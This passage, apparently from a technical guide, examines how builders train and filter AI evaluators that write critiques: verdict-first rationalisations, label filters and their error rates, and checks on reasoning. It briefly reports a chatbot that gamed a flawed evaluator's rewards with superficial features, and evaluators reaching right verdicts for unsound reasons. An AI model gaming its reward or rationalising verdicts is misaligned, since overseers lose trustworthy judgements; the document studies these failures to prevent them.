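The second example is a real answer from WizardLM, an open-weight chatbot. The answer is a C++ program that should count how often a given word appears in a file. A line in the loop overwrites the search word, so the program counts every word in the file. GPT-4 found the error but still gave the program a 3. The student praised the program as correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

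A single failure on code doesn't prove much, especially from a 13-billion-parameter model. Still, the flaw in the photosynthesis answer is easy to see, while the program looks competent and comes with a confident explanation. An evaluator is most useful for answers like the program. The student's correlation with GPT-4 was also much lower on real models' answers, at about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because their training questions are longer and more detailed than the questions in those benchmarks. The source of the answers may also matter, but their tests don't separate the two effects.

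A builder can choose the flaws more carefully. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes training data for models that criticise the actions of AI agents operating a computer's graphical interface. The builders created wrong actions to represent specific types of failure, and gave GPT-4o the type and cause of each error when they asked it for reasons. This should make the reasons more precise, but the data can cover only failures that somebody thought of in advance. The builders also discarded records in which GPT-4o's own judgement contradicted the label. That check is fairly weak for the wrong actions, because GPT-4o had already been told what the error was.

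The alternative is to fix the verdict but use real answers. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to train models that review their own solutions to maths problems. Xu and colleagues collected attempts from two strong open-weight models, checked each result against the known answer, and told the model writing the critique whether the attempt was right. Their data therefore combine natural mistakes with reliable verdicts. They call knowing whether the attempt was right indispensable for good critiques, but they don't report a test without this information.

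They also tested whether each critique of a wrong attempt was useful by having a model read it and try the problem again. They kept the record only if the new answer was correct. They did not test critiques of correct attempts this way. The whole approach depends on having an answer key, so it would work for calculating the price of a coat but not for judging whether a message is formal enough for one's boss.

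### Explanation or rationalisation

A critique written for a given verdict may be a rationalisation, giving plausible reasons that played no part in reaching the verdict and may not support it. If a builder asks the teacher why an answer deserves a 2, it will probably list faults whether or not the answer has them. The teacher can justify a wrong verdict just as easily, and some builders use this to produce rejected critiques for DPO.

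The technique is older than distilled evaluators. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, answer questions with written reasons, trained it on the reasons that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. The model could learn nothing from questions it got wrong, so for those they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasons again. They then removed the hint from the training data, as if the model had answered without it. They called this rationalisation.

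Showing the model the answer and asking it for reasons raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but made almost no difference on school maths problems. Reasons written this way can therefore be useful for training, but they covered only 8.5% of the training questions for Zelikman and colleagues' final CommonsenseQA model, while reasons written without a hint covered 78.2%. By contrast, every critique in the Feedback Collection was written to fit a score.

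Zelikman and colleagues also warned that models produce many poor reasons on tasks where they can easily guess right, such as binary decisions. Choosing between two answers is a binary decision. One common failure was to assert that the chosen answer had the property the question asked for, without explaining why. The equivalent in a critique would be to claim that answer B is better because it is clearer and more accurate.

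*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares several ways of using a known answer when a teacher writes reasoning for a student. Performance improved when the teacher tried first and, only if it failed, was given the correct answer and asked to correct its reasoning. Supplying the answer every time made the student worse. The experiment tested question answering rather than grading, but it suggests that a builder who has labels should let the teacher judge first and reveal the label only when the teacher's judgement is wrong.

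#### A test on evaluators

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested verdict-first critiques by training Llama 3.1 8B to choose the better of two answers. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one version on its own critiques, keeping only those that reached the right verdict, and another on critiques written with the right verdict already given.

On new pairs from the same dataset, the verdict-first version did clearly better than the version trained by SFT on its own critiques, which had 67.4% accuracy, and matched a version trained by DPO, which had 73.9%. But on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety, the verdict-first version did worse than Llama with no extra training. Repeating the experiment with a dataset of reasoning problems gave the same result.

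One would expect this if the student had learned to write convincing critiques without learning to judge. Mahan and colleagues propose instead that the critiques were unlike anything Llama would have written, so it could imitate them on familiar material but not on new tasks.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained Llama on critiques that GPT-4 had written without being given the verdict, again keeping only those that reached the right one. Accuracy on RewardBench was 70.5%, compared with about 77% for training on Llama's own critiques. Because these GPT-4 critiques also did harm, the main problem may be learning from another model's reasoning, which would affect most distilled evaluators, not just those trained on verdict-first data. Further rounds of training on Llama's own critiques undid most or all of the harm.

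#### Can a builder detect rationalisations?

Judges are easily influenced by information unrelated to an answer's quality. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other, with labels stating what kind of system had written each one. The judges saw the labels first swapped, then correct. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed.

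When the judges had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone, the figure fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of this improvement probably comes from ties, which the judges declared much more often under the stricter procedure. The study covers only small models and summaries, and it tested labels rather than assigned verdicts. But an assigned verdict is a much more direct hint than a label, so a teacher is unlikely to ignore it.

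Requiring the teacher to quote the answer would also help with verdict-first data, because a builder can check automatically that the quoted words appear there. The teacher could still choose quotations to suit the verdict it was given, so its judgement wouldn't be independent.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) has one model write reasoning from a question and its known answer, and keeps the reasoning only if it leads the student to that answer. To apply this check to critiques, a builder would delete the sentence that states the verdict and see whether the student could infer it from the rest. A critique that merely calls answer B clearer and more accurate would pass, because it points to the right winner without explaining anything. A critique that describes a fault the answer doesn't have could pass for the same reason.

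Filters for this kind of data reduce the problem. *HEAL* (2026), a method for distilling reasoning, includes one that removes suspicious shortcuts from reasoning written with the answer in view. The paper reports fewer bad examples after filtering but acknowledges that some of the remaining ones may be plausible but logically invalid.

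## Filtering critiques against a known answer

Builders who have labels can use them to remove some of the teacher's mistakes. The most common filter keeps a critique only if its verdict matches the label. In the coat example, it would keep only critiques that preferred answer B, regardless of what they said about percentages.

Li and colleagues applied this filter to GPT-4's comparisons for Auto-J and also discarded any they could not convert to a single format. This left 3,436 training pairs.

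GPT-4 agreed with people on 62.3% of Auto-J's test pairs. At that rate, Li and colleagues would have needed about 5,500 comparisons to have 3,436 left after filtering. The true number may differ because the test set has 24 pairs from every scenario and the training set is less even. The losses don't show in common scenarios, where the limit of 100 pairs per scenario left spare pairs to replace the discarded ones, but rare scenarios had no spares.

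Later projects use the same rule with other teachers. *Libra* (2025), for example, describes sampling judgements from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and keeping those that match known labels, for both single scores and pairwise comparisons.

### What a match with the label is worth

Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and there are no ties. The teacher picks the better answer with probability *a*, the label is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. The filter keeps a pair if both are right, but also if both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong verdicts must agree. Therefore:

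- share of pairs kept = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)
- share of kept verdicts that are right = *ah* ÷ [*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

The table shows 1,000 pairs with *a* = 0.80 and *h* = 0.75.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 600 kept | 200 discarded |
| Teacher wrong | 150 discarded | 50 kept |

The filter keeps 65% of the pairs, and about 92% of the kept verdicts are right, compared with 80% before filtering. However, the teacher was right on 200 of the 350 discarded pairs. The filter discards more right verdicts than wrong ones whenever the label is less accurate than the teacher, which is plausible if the teacher is a strong model and the label is a single anonymous vote. With more accurate labels (*h* = 0.95), the filter would keep 77% of the pairs, and 99% of their verdicts would be right. With *h* = 0.50, it would discard half the pairs and leave accuracy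 at 80%.

The filter also works better when there are more possible verdicts. If ties are allowed, a wrong verdict from the teacher matches a wrong label only when both are wrong in the same way. If they matched in half of the 50 cases above, 96% of the kept verdicts would be right. Auto-J's three-way labels may therefore have worked better than the two-way formula suggests. Scores from 1 to 5 make accidental matches even rarer, but the filter then also discards a sensible critique that ends in a 4 when the label is a 3.

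#### When the teacher and the label make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't. A long, confident answer can mislead both people and language models. If *c* is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, the filter keeps *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*c* of the pairs, and (*a* + *h* − 1 + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *h* − 1 + 2*c*) of the kept verdicts are right. The teacher's accuracy and the labels' accuracy stay constant across the rows below.

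| Pairs on which both are wrong, per 1,000 | Pairs kept | Kept verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (independent errors) | 650 | 92% |
| 100 | 750 | 87% |
| 140 | 830 | 83% |
| 200 | 950 | 79% |

In the last row, the labels contain all of the teacher's mistakes, so the filter removes only correct verdicts and leaves the data slightly worse. A builder who compared the teachers only by how many critiques passed would rank this one the best of the four.

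The mistakes that survive the filter also tend to be alike. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 pairs the worse answer is longer and more polished, and that the teacher is right on 20% of these pairs and the label on 15%. On the other 800, the teacher is right 95% of the time and the label 90%. This gives the third row of the table. The filter keeps 142 of the 200 pairs, and 136 of those have the wrong verdict. Training on them would quite consistently teach the student to prefer the more polished answer.

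Labels from an answer key don't reflect people's tastes, but they contain other errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions, with rewards based on either a judge or an answer key. On NQ-open, one of three datasets, the key accepted an answer only if its text matched a short reference, and it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that an audit counted as right. On the other two datasets, it rejected 4% to 13%.

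In the same experiments, mistakes that followed a pattern caused more refusals than random ones. The judges wrongly rejected many answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama models trained on their decisions then refused to answer 83% of new country questions that the original Llama almost always got right. When the experimenters instead rejected answers at random and equally often, the models refused 42%. These models were learning to answer questions rather than grade them, but a student evaluator would probably also pick up patterned label errors more readily than random ones.

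### Several tries at the same pair

Builders often ask the teacher for several critiques of each pair and keep one or more whose verdict matches the label. This is called rejection sampling, and some builders do it with the student's own critiques. Sampling several critiques keeps more of the pairs that the teacher often misjudges in the training data. If the teacher picks the better answer only 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent critiques matches the label is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

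Allowing four tries also lets lucky guesses through the filter. A teacher that guessed at random would match a two-way label at least once in four tries with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. With five equally likely scores, the probability would be 59%. The teacher could then write a plausible critique to justify its guess, and the filter would not catch it.

Extra tries also weaken the filter's protection against wrong labels. Suppose the teacher in the first table is right on 80% of its tries at every pair. When the label is wrong, a single try matches it 20% of the time, but at least one of four tries matches it 59% of the time. If the builder keeps one matching critique per pair after four tries, 90% of the pairs survive and 84% of their verdicts are right. With unlimited tries, every pair would survive and the verdicts would be as accurate as the labels, at 75%.

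A real teacher tends to repeat its verdict on the same pair, so the effect is usually smaller than this. Keeping every matching critique would also avoid the effect, because 92% of those critiques would still have the right verdict, but the easy pairs would then supply most of the data.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Models often choose the same answer as people but give flawed reasons for it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people gave written reasons for their preferences. When a model chose the same answer as people, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for an open-weight evaluator with 7 billion parameters.

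On maths problems, the same researchers almost never found a right answer with invalid working. They attribute this to the number of possible answers, since the solution to an equation is much harder to guess than which of two answers is better. In one of their examples, the evaluator compares two answers about what caused the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but it praises that answer's structure and calls both factually correct. The human critic preferred the first because the second was historically inaccurate.

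Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more models in *R-Align*. Gemini 3 Pro prepared a reference critique for each pair, using people's written reasons where they existed and otherwise only the label. It then checked whether each model's critique identified the decisive differences. The table shows, for three sets of pairs, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons failed this check.

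| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B, a specialised open-weight evaluator | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Stronger models and models that reasoned before answering did better, so a current proprietary teacher would probably have lower rates than these 2025 models. But the figures depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 is 12% here and 26% in the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues. A critique may also fail because it gives a good reason that the reference critique doesn't mention. Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest models rarely fail, which suggests that most pairs have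 one clear deciding reason. But strong models could also agree with Gemini 3 Pro because they share its tendencies.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split people's own reasons into separate points instead of relying on a model's reference critique. They counted how many of these points each evaluator recovered in a list of five reasons, and even the best models recovered only about 40%. The method separates models with similar accuracy, but a reason that matches none of the points isn't necessarily wrong, because an evaluator can make a sound point that no person wrote down.

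One of their examples asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that people preferred. o3's reasons included that the losing answer was too long and never named the product, and they matched three of the four human points. o3-mini's reasons matched none. It praised the winner's emoji, its clear labels, and its heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Both critiques would pass a filter that checked only the verdict.

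#### Why the reasons matter if the verdict is right

An experiment by Lai and colleagues suggests that the soundness of an evaluator's reasons matters even to a builder who only needs its verdicts. They used two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to score a chatbot's answers during training. The evaluators were about equally accurate on the usual benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons much more often. Training on Qwen3-14B's verdicts improved the chatbot, whereas training on RRM-32B's verdicts eventually made it much worse, even though the scores RRM-32B gave it kept rising. The chatbot had presumably learned to produce superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded.

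Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for matching the label. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that share hardly changed. Training a student by SFT on filtered critiques could have the same effect, because the filter keeps any critique that reaches the correct verdict, even one that relies on emoji.

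### The pairs that disappear

The filter is least likely to keep the pairs that are hardest to judge. Suppose the teacher and the label are each right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones, with independent errors. The filter would keep about 90% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones. If the two kinds were equally common before filtering, hard pairs would make up 36% of the filtered data. The verdicts on these hard pairs would also be less reliable than those on the easy ones, with only 69% correct.

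Filtering against a known answer would remove more examples from some kinds of question than from others. For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge pairs from existing preference datasets and found that about 25% of its judgements contradicted the label, mostly on the harder chat questions. In Auto-J's tests, GPT-4 agreed with people on 68.3% of the pairs about code but on only 51.4% of those about exam questions, so a filter would have removed nearly half of the exam pairs.

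Some disagreements between the proprietary model's judgement and the known answer are errors, and others are cases in which reasonable people differ. Filtering removes most of both, so the better answer is nearly always obvious in the remaining training data. A student trained on this data may learn to sound equally sure about everything.

#### Keeping more of the hard pairs

One remedy is to discard easy pairs as well. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a pool of 100,000 judgements, of which 6.1% were hard. Sampling by topic, difficulty and winner cut the pool to 7,900 and raised the hard share to 16.8%, but the number of hard judgements fell from about 6,100 to about 1,300.

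Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, sampled several judgements for each item and discarded the wrong ones. They also dropped any item on which every judgement was right, because it was too easy. If every judgement was wrong, they could add the correct choice to the prompt as a hint, but the resulting critiques sometimes relied on shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

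Chen and colleagues kept all their hard pairs. When Claude's judgement contradicted the label, they gave the failed judgement and the right answer to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a corrected version. This gave them slightly under 9,000 training examples. The corrected critiques have the same weakness as all critiques written to fit a verdict, and because they replace Claude's failures, that weakness mainly affects the hard pairs.

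The method also depends heavily on the labels being correct. In the first table, changing the teacher's verdicts to match the labels in all 350 disagreements would make 200 right verdicts wrong, leaving the data 75% accurate, which is worse than the teacher's unfiltered verdicts. Chen and colleagues cleaned their preference data beforehand, removing about 30% of one dataset after finding that its rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. This eliminated an easy way to guess the label, but it wouldn't have corrected wrong labels.

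A diagnosis of the mistake may be more useful than the right answer alone. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student rewrote its failed maths solutions using a teacher's critique and the correct answer. Removing the critique lowered the student's average score after training by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary distillation, while removing the answer lowered it by only 0.9 points. The paper suggests that a student given only the answer learns to state answers without deriving them. An evaluator given only the right verdict might similarly learn to name winners without working out which response is better.

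### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Checking more than the final verdict can reduce the number of critiques that match the known answer by luck. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to evaluators of maths solutions. The teacher, the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview, judged every step of solutions whose steps people had already labelled. One filter kept a critique only if it agreed with the labels on every step, and the other checked only whether its last judgement fitted the final answer.

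The strict filter kept 65,000 critiques and the loose one 128,000, but the student trained on the larger set was clearly worse. Solutions in the main training set average nine or ten steps, so random guesses would almost never get every step right. A critique that called every step correct would still pass whenever the solution had no mistakes, which is a good reason to include as many flawed solutions as sound ones, as the paper does. Some critiques with bad reasoning may still get through, as the paper acknowledges.

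Most questions don't have steps that people can mark right or wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead asked models whether a critique was sound, and got poor results on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the two models compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, they judged 92% and 86% correctly. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that having a human critique for comparison helps.

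#### EnGRICH

People rarely write down why they prefer an answer, because it takes much longer than choosing one. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to use a small number of human critiques to check critiques of many more pairs. Its data had 60,000 pairs with preference labels, of which 12,000 also had human critiques from HelpSteer3. A large Qwen model turned each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should cover. The researchers then trained one small model to write such a list for any pair, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.

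If a critique has *m* matched points, *u* missing ones and *e* incorrect ones, its score is 2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*). For the coat question, the list might have four points:

| Key point | What the critique contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A's price is wrong | "Answer A gets the price wrong" | Matched |
| Answer A takes the 25% rise from the old price | "because it leaves out the rise" | Incorrect |
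| Answer B's price is right | "Answer B correctly gives $75" | Matched |
| Answer B shows both steps | Nothing | Missing |

The score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. An ordinary label filter would accept this critique even though it misdescribes the mistake.

The evaluator trains by reinforcement learning on its own critiques. A critique gets no reward if its verdict is wrong, however good its reasons. If the verdict is right, it gets one point plus a bonus that depends on the score above, so poor reasons reduce the reward but don't eliminate it. A builder filtering a teacher's critiques could use the same score to choose the best of several that matched the label, although Li, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

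Their method also tries to recover hard pairs. If every attempt at a pair gives the wrong verdict, the evaluator receives one of its failed critiques with the marked list and tries again without seeing the label. The list may still reveal the winner, as it would in the coat example, but it also contains the reasons. The new critique replaces the failed one only if its verdict is right.

The table shows how a 12-billion-parameter evaluator performed when the researchers removed parts of the method. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. The last column is the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose main arguments, according to GPT-5.5, agreed too little with the human critique.

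| Version | Accuracy | Right verdicts with unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempt at failed pairs | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No bonus for good reasons | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Reasons checked only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |

An evaluator trained only to match labels and follow the required format reached 67.4%. Checking the reasons therefore improved the verdicts as well as the critiques, including on pairs that no one had written about. A 4-billion-parameter evaluator showed similar gains in accuracy.

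The fall in unreliable critiques may be somewhat smaller on datasets other than HelpSteer3, which also supplied the human critiques used for training. The method also depends on correct labels, because if a person chose the wrong answer, an evaluator that disagreed for excellent reasons would receive no reward. Even after this checking, about one in six correct verdicts still came with an unreliable critique.

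## Filtering critiques when no label exists

Many judgements, such as whether an email is formal enough for one's boss, have no human vote or answer key to serve as a label. The builder can still check the teacher's output for internal consistency, or compare it with more output from the same teacher or with the opinion of another model or a person. These checks also matter when a teacher has written its critiques to fit a known verdict, because a label filter would keep all of them for ending with the right verdict.

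| Filter | What it takes in | What it removes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The text of the output | Missing verdicts and scores that are off the scale | Any wrong verdict in the right format |
| Both orders | Two verdicts on one pair, with the answers swapped | Verdicts that depend on position | A preference for the longer answer |
| Majority vote | Several samples from one model | Minority verdicts, and pairs with no clear majority | Mistakes that the model usually makes |
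| Consistency check | The critique and its verdict | Critiques that argue for a different verdict | False critiques that support the verdict |
| Reward model | A question and an answer, or a critique | Text with a low score | Faults that the reward model doesn't penalise |
| Review | The whole record | Records that another model or a person disputes | Errors that the reviewer shares |
| Test by use | A critique and a revision based on it | Critiques that don't lead to a better answer | Poor critiques that a capable model ignores |

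### Selene Mini

Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that Atla released in January 2025, was trained on data that went through several of these filters. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes 577,000 data points from 16 public datasets, consisting of pairwise comparisons, scores, and classifications such as yes or no. The datasets already included verdicts, but not all of these were labels in the strict sense. In one of the datasets, the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 wrote each answer to fit an assigned score.

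For each data point, a language model wrote one critique arguing for the dataset's verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. In comparisons and classifications, the wrong verdict was the opposite of the right one. If the right verdict was a tie, Atla picked one answer at random as the winner. Wrong scores were at least two points from the right score, so a 2 became a 4 or a 5. The right evaluation then served as the chosen output and the wrong one as the rejected output for a version of DPO.

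In one record, a novelist asks for a funny author's note for a comic mystery, and the answer is a flat paragraph that admits not knowing how to be funny. The chosen critique gives the answer 1 out of 5 because it contains no humour. The rejected critique gives it 3, praising its light-hearted tone and asking for sharper jokes.

#### Simple rules

Atla first removed duplicates, empty values and text in alphabets other than Latin and Greek. It also left out older datasets, because the models that generated them were usually weaker.

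Rules like these take little compute, but a format check removes very little of a current teacher's output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to classify pairs of sentences, and fewer than 0.1% of the replies had no readable verdict. Small students make more format errors, including readable scores that fall outside the requested scale. Leng and colleagues asked Ke and colleagues' student, which had learned a ten-point scale, to score answers from 1 to 3. Its scores were wrong by about three points on average, and since a score within the requested scale can be wrong by at most two points, some must have fallen outside it.

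#### Does the critique support the verdict?

In Atla's data, the critique didn't support the verdict that followed it in 23.7% of the rejected evaluations, but only 0.8% of the chosen ones. The likely reason is that a model arguing for something false tends to go back to saying what is true. If asked to argue for answer A in the coat example, it might explain that A calculates the 25% rise from the wrong amount and then still choose A.

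Atla prompted a model to compare each critique with its verdict and removed the inconsistent chosen evaluations, but it doesn't report removing the inconsistent rejected ones. About 70% of the training pairs included critiques, so if the 23.7% inconsistency rate held throughout, about 96,000 rejected outputs had critiques that contradicted their verdicts. Training on them with DPO may have discouraged some sound criticism, but it may also have taught the student not to contradict itself. After training, the student's critiques and verdicts disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test evaluations.

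A consistency check can miss many wrong verdicts. Among the rejected evaluations, about 76% of the critiques for wrong verdicts supported those verdicts, so a builder who had only this check would have kept those critiques.

#### Scoring by a reward model

Atla also used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to filter four of its largest datasets, which it suspected contained both good and bad data. It dropped every data point that scored below a threshold. To set each dataset's threshold and decide whether to use the dataset at all, Atla trained trial models on that dataset alone and tested them.

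An appendix compares subsets of equal size, for example 20,000 data points selected by ArmoRM and 20,000 chosen at random. Models trained on the selected data did much better for some datasets, but only slightly differently for others. A builder therefore can't assume that filtering with a reward model will help. Checking this requires trial runs on test sets with known verdicts, so the filter still depends partly on labels.

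ArmoRM scored the raw data before the critiques existed, so it could not filter out bad critiques. A reward model that selects answers for an evaluator's training data may also remove the bad answers the evaluator needs.

### Asking the same model again

A builder can swap the order of the two answers, query the teacher model again, and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but a teacher biased towards long answers will choose the same one in both orders, so the filter will keep that verdict.

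Leng and colleagues' test results for GPT-4o mini, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, give some indication of how useful this check is. They report how often the model gave the same verdict in both orders, and how often that verdict was also right. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which is the share of consistent verdicts that were right.

| Test set | Same verdict in both orders | Share of those verdicts that were right |
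|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench, with pairs like those in the Preference Collection | 90.4% | 96% |
| Auto-J's test pairs, in English | 79.9% | 74% |
| JudgeBench, with difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 69.1% | 70% |

On JudgeBench, the filter would discard almost a third of the pairs, and 30% of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. If GPT-4o mini never returned a tie, its accuracy before filtering was about 64%, so filtering would add only six points. The check works best on easy pairs, where the teacher already makes the fewest errors.

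#### Majority vote

Repeated sampling can also provide a substitute for a label. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, used it to train a judge of answers about images. The judge, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, generated its own training data. For questions with short answers, it sampled 16 answers to each question. If at least five samples agreed, the most common answer became the better one in a pair, and a different answer chosen at random became the worse one. For longer answers such as captions, the model created the worse version by inserting errors into its own text. In one example, it changed a downtown area with skyscrapers in afternoon sunlight to a suburb with colonial buildings in evening moonlight.

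The model then judged these pairs, and the researchers kept a judgement only if it chose the supposedly better answer in both orders of presentation. They trained the model on those judgements and repeated the process. The share of data that passed rose from 19% initially to 43% by the fourth round. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later critiques had better reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier ones in 10%, which suggests that the model had not just learned to reproduce its own assumptions.

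Lin and colleagues also built pairs using the answer keys that came with the questions, but training on the majority-vote pairs gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on average on two groups of test questions. Part of this advantage came from the amount of data. More majority-vote pairs passed the filter, and cutting them to the same number reduced the advantage. The researchers suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, but this applies to both sets of pairs. Another possible explanation is that the majority-vote pairs left out questions on which the model was mostly guessing, so it could give sounder reasons for the rest.

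A builder could instead take a majority vote on the teacher's verdicts. This makes the verdict more stable, but it improves accuracy only on pairs the teacher usually judges correctly. Suppose the teacher's samples are independent, and it chooses the better answer 70% of the time on one pair and 30% on another. A majority of 15 samples would be right 95% of the time on the first pair but only 5% on the second.

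### Review by other models and by people

Leng and colleagues had models review every part of the records for Praetor, their evaluator. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, scored the questions, answers, criteria and reference answers. The team dropped questions and answers with low scores, had weak criteria rewritten until they scored well, and kept the better of two reference answers. GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5 served as judges, and their scores had to match. Qwen2.5-72B then removed records whose critique didn't fit the score.

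The human reviewers rated the other parts of the records about as highly as the critiques, with averages from 2.68 out of 3 for questions to 2.81 for reference answers.

To test the filters, Leng and colleagues trained a student on the same amount of unfiltered data. Its average correlation on single answers fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and its agreement on pairs fell from 65.7% to 62.8%. Filtering therefore had a somewhat larger effect than question-specific criteria did. The experiment removed all the filters at once, so it doesn't show which ones mattered.

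The test also slightly favours the filters. DeepSeek-V2.5 helped to judge the training data, and the labels on several test sets were verdicts that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 agreed on, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match with DeepSeek-V2.5's standards. The reviewers weren't fully independent of the material either, because all three models wrote some of the answers. Qwen2.5-72B was therefore sometimes scoring its own work.

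#### A proprietary model as the filter

*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) tests whether it is better to have a strong proprietary model choose the critiques, using feedback on school essays. GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each quality of each essay, such as its content or word choice. It then picked the best and worst of the eight, using its best-performing prompt. Separately, three Llama models, each with about 3 billion parameters, rated the same feedback for how specific, helpful and valid it was.

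The researchers trained student models to score essays and write feedback, using either the best or the worst feedback from each filter. The table shows how well the models' scores matched human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. A perfect match scores 1.

| Feedback in the training data | Llama 3 8B student | Qwen3 8B student |
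|---|---|---|
| None, only scores | 0.528 | 0.689 |
| Worst, according to GPT-5.1 | 0.558 | 0.678 |
| Best, according to GPT-5.1 | 0.561 | 0.681 |
| Worst, according to the small models | 0.562 | 0.676 |
| Best, according to the small models | 0.580 | 0.692 |

GPT-5.1's choices made almost no difference. The Qwen student did better with no feedback than with the feedback GPT-5.1 ranked best. The small models' choices had a modest effect. It was smaller than the variation between test runs, but it appeared for every quality of the essays and for both students.

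Three education experts compared pieces of feedback and judged which was more helpful. GPT-5.1 agreed with them in 62% of cases, and the small Llama model in 86%. The experts also rated how useful the feedback selected by the small models was for revising the essay, giving the best 4.67 out of 5 and the worst 1.30.

The small models did well because Chu and colleagues had trained them for this one task, which took a good deal of data. They trained the validity model on the Feedback Collection to tell whether a critique matched the description of the assigned score or of a different one. The specificity model learned to prefer feedback that quoted more of the essay. A filter like this could favour critiques that quote at length over shorter ones that identify the main problem.

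### Testing a critique by using it

A good critique of a flawed answer should help someone correct it. Xu and colleagues applied this test to critiques of wrong maths attempts. A builder can use it more widely by keeping a critique only if a revision based on it is better than the original answer. In the coat example, a critique explaining that the 25% rise applies to $60 should lead to the right price. A critique that only asks for a clearer explanation will probably improve the explanation but leave the wrong price of $80 unchanged.

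*MMC* (2025) describes a version for questions about images. A model revises each wrong answer ten times using the critique, and the number of correct revisions determines whether the critique counts as useful. This requires a known answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) avoids this by comparing the revised answers with the original one, so nobody has to rate the critique directly. Without a label, though, another model usually has to decide which answer is better.

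*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a check against a rubric finds the critique relevant and useful. The paper includes the rubric check because a model can reach the right answer after reading a vague or irrelevant critique. Only the rubric check works without a known answer.

In this method, the critic is weaker than the model it teaches, which reverses the usual arrangement in distillation. In one experiment, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of Phi-4, which has 14 billion. The idea is that a critic can notice that an answer has missed a condition without being able to solve the problem.

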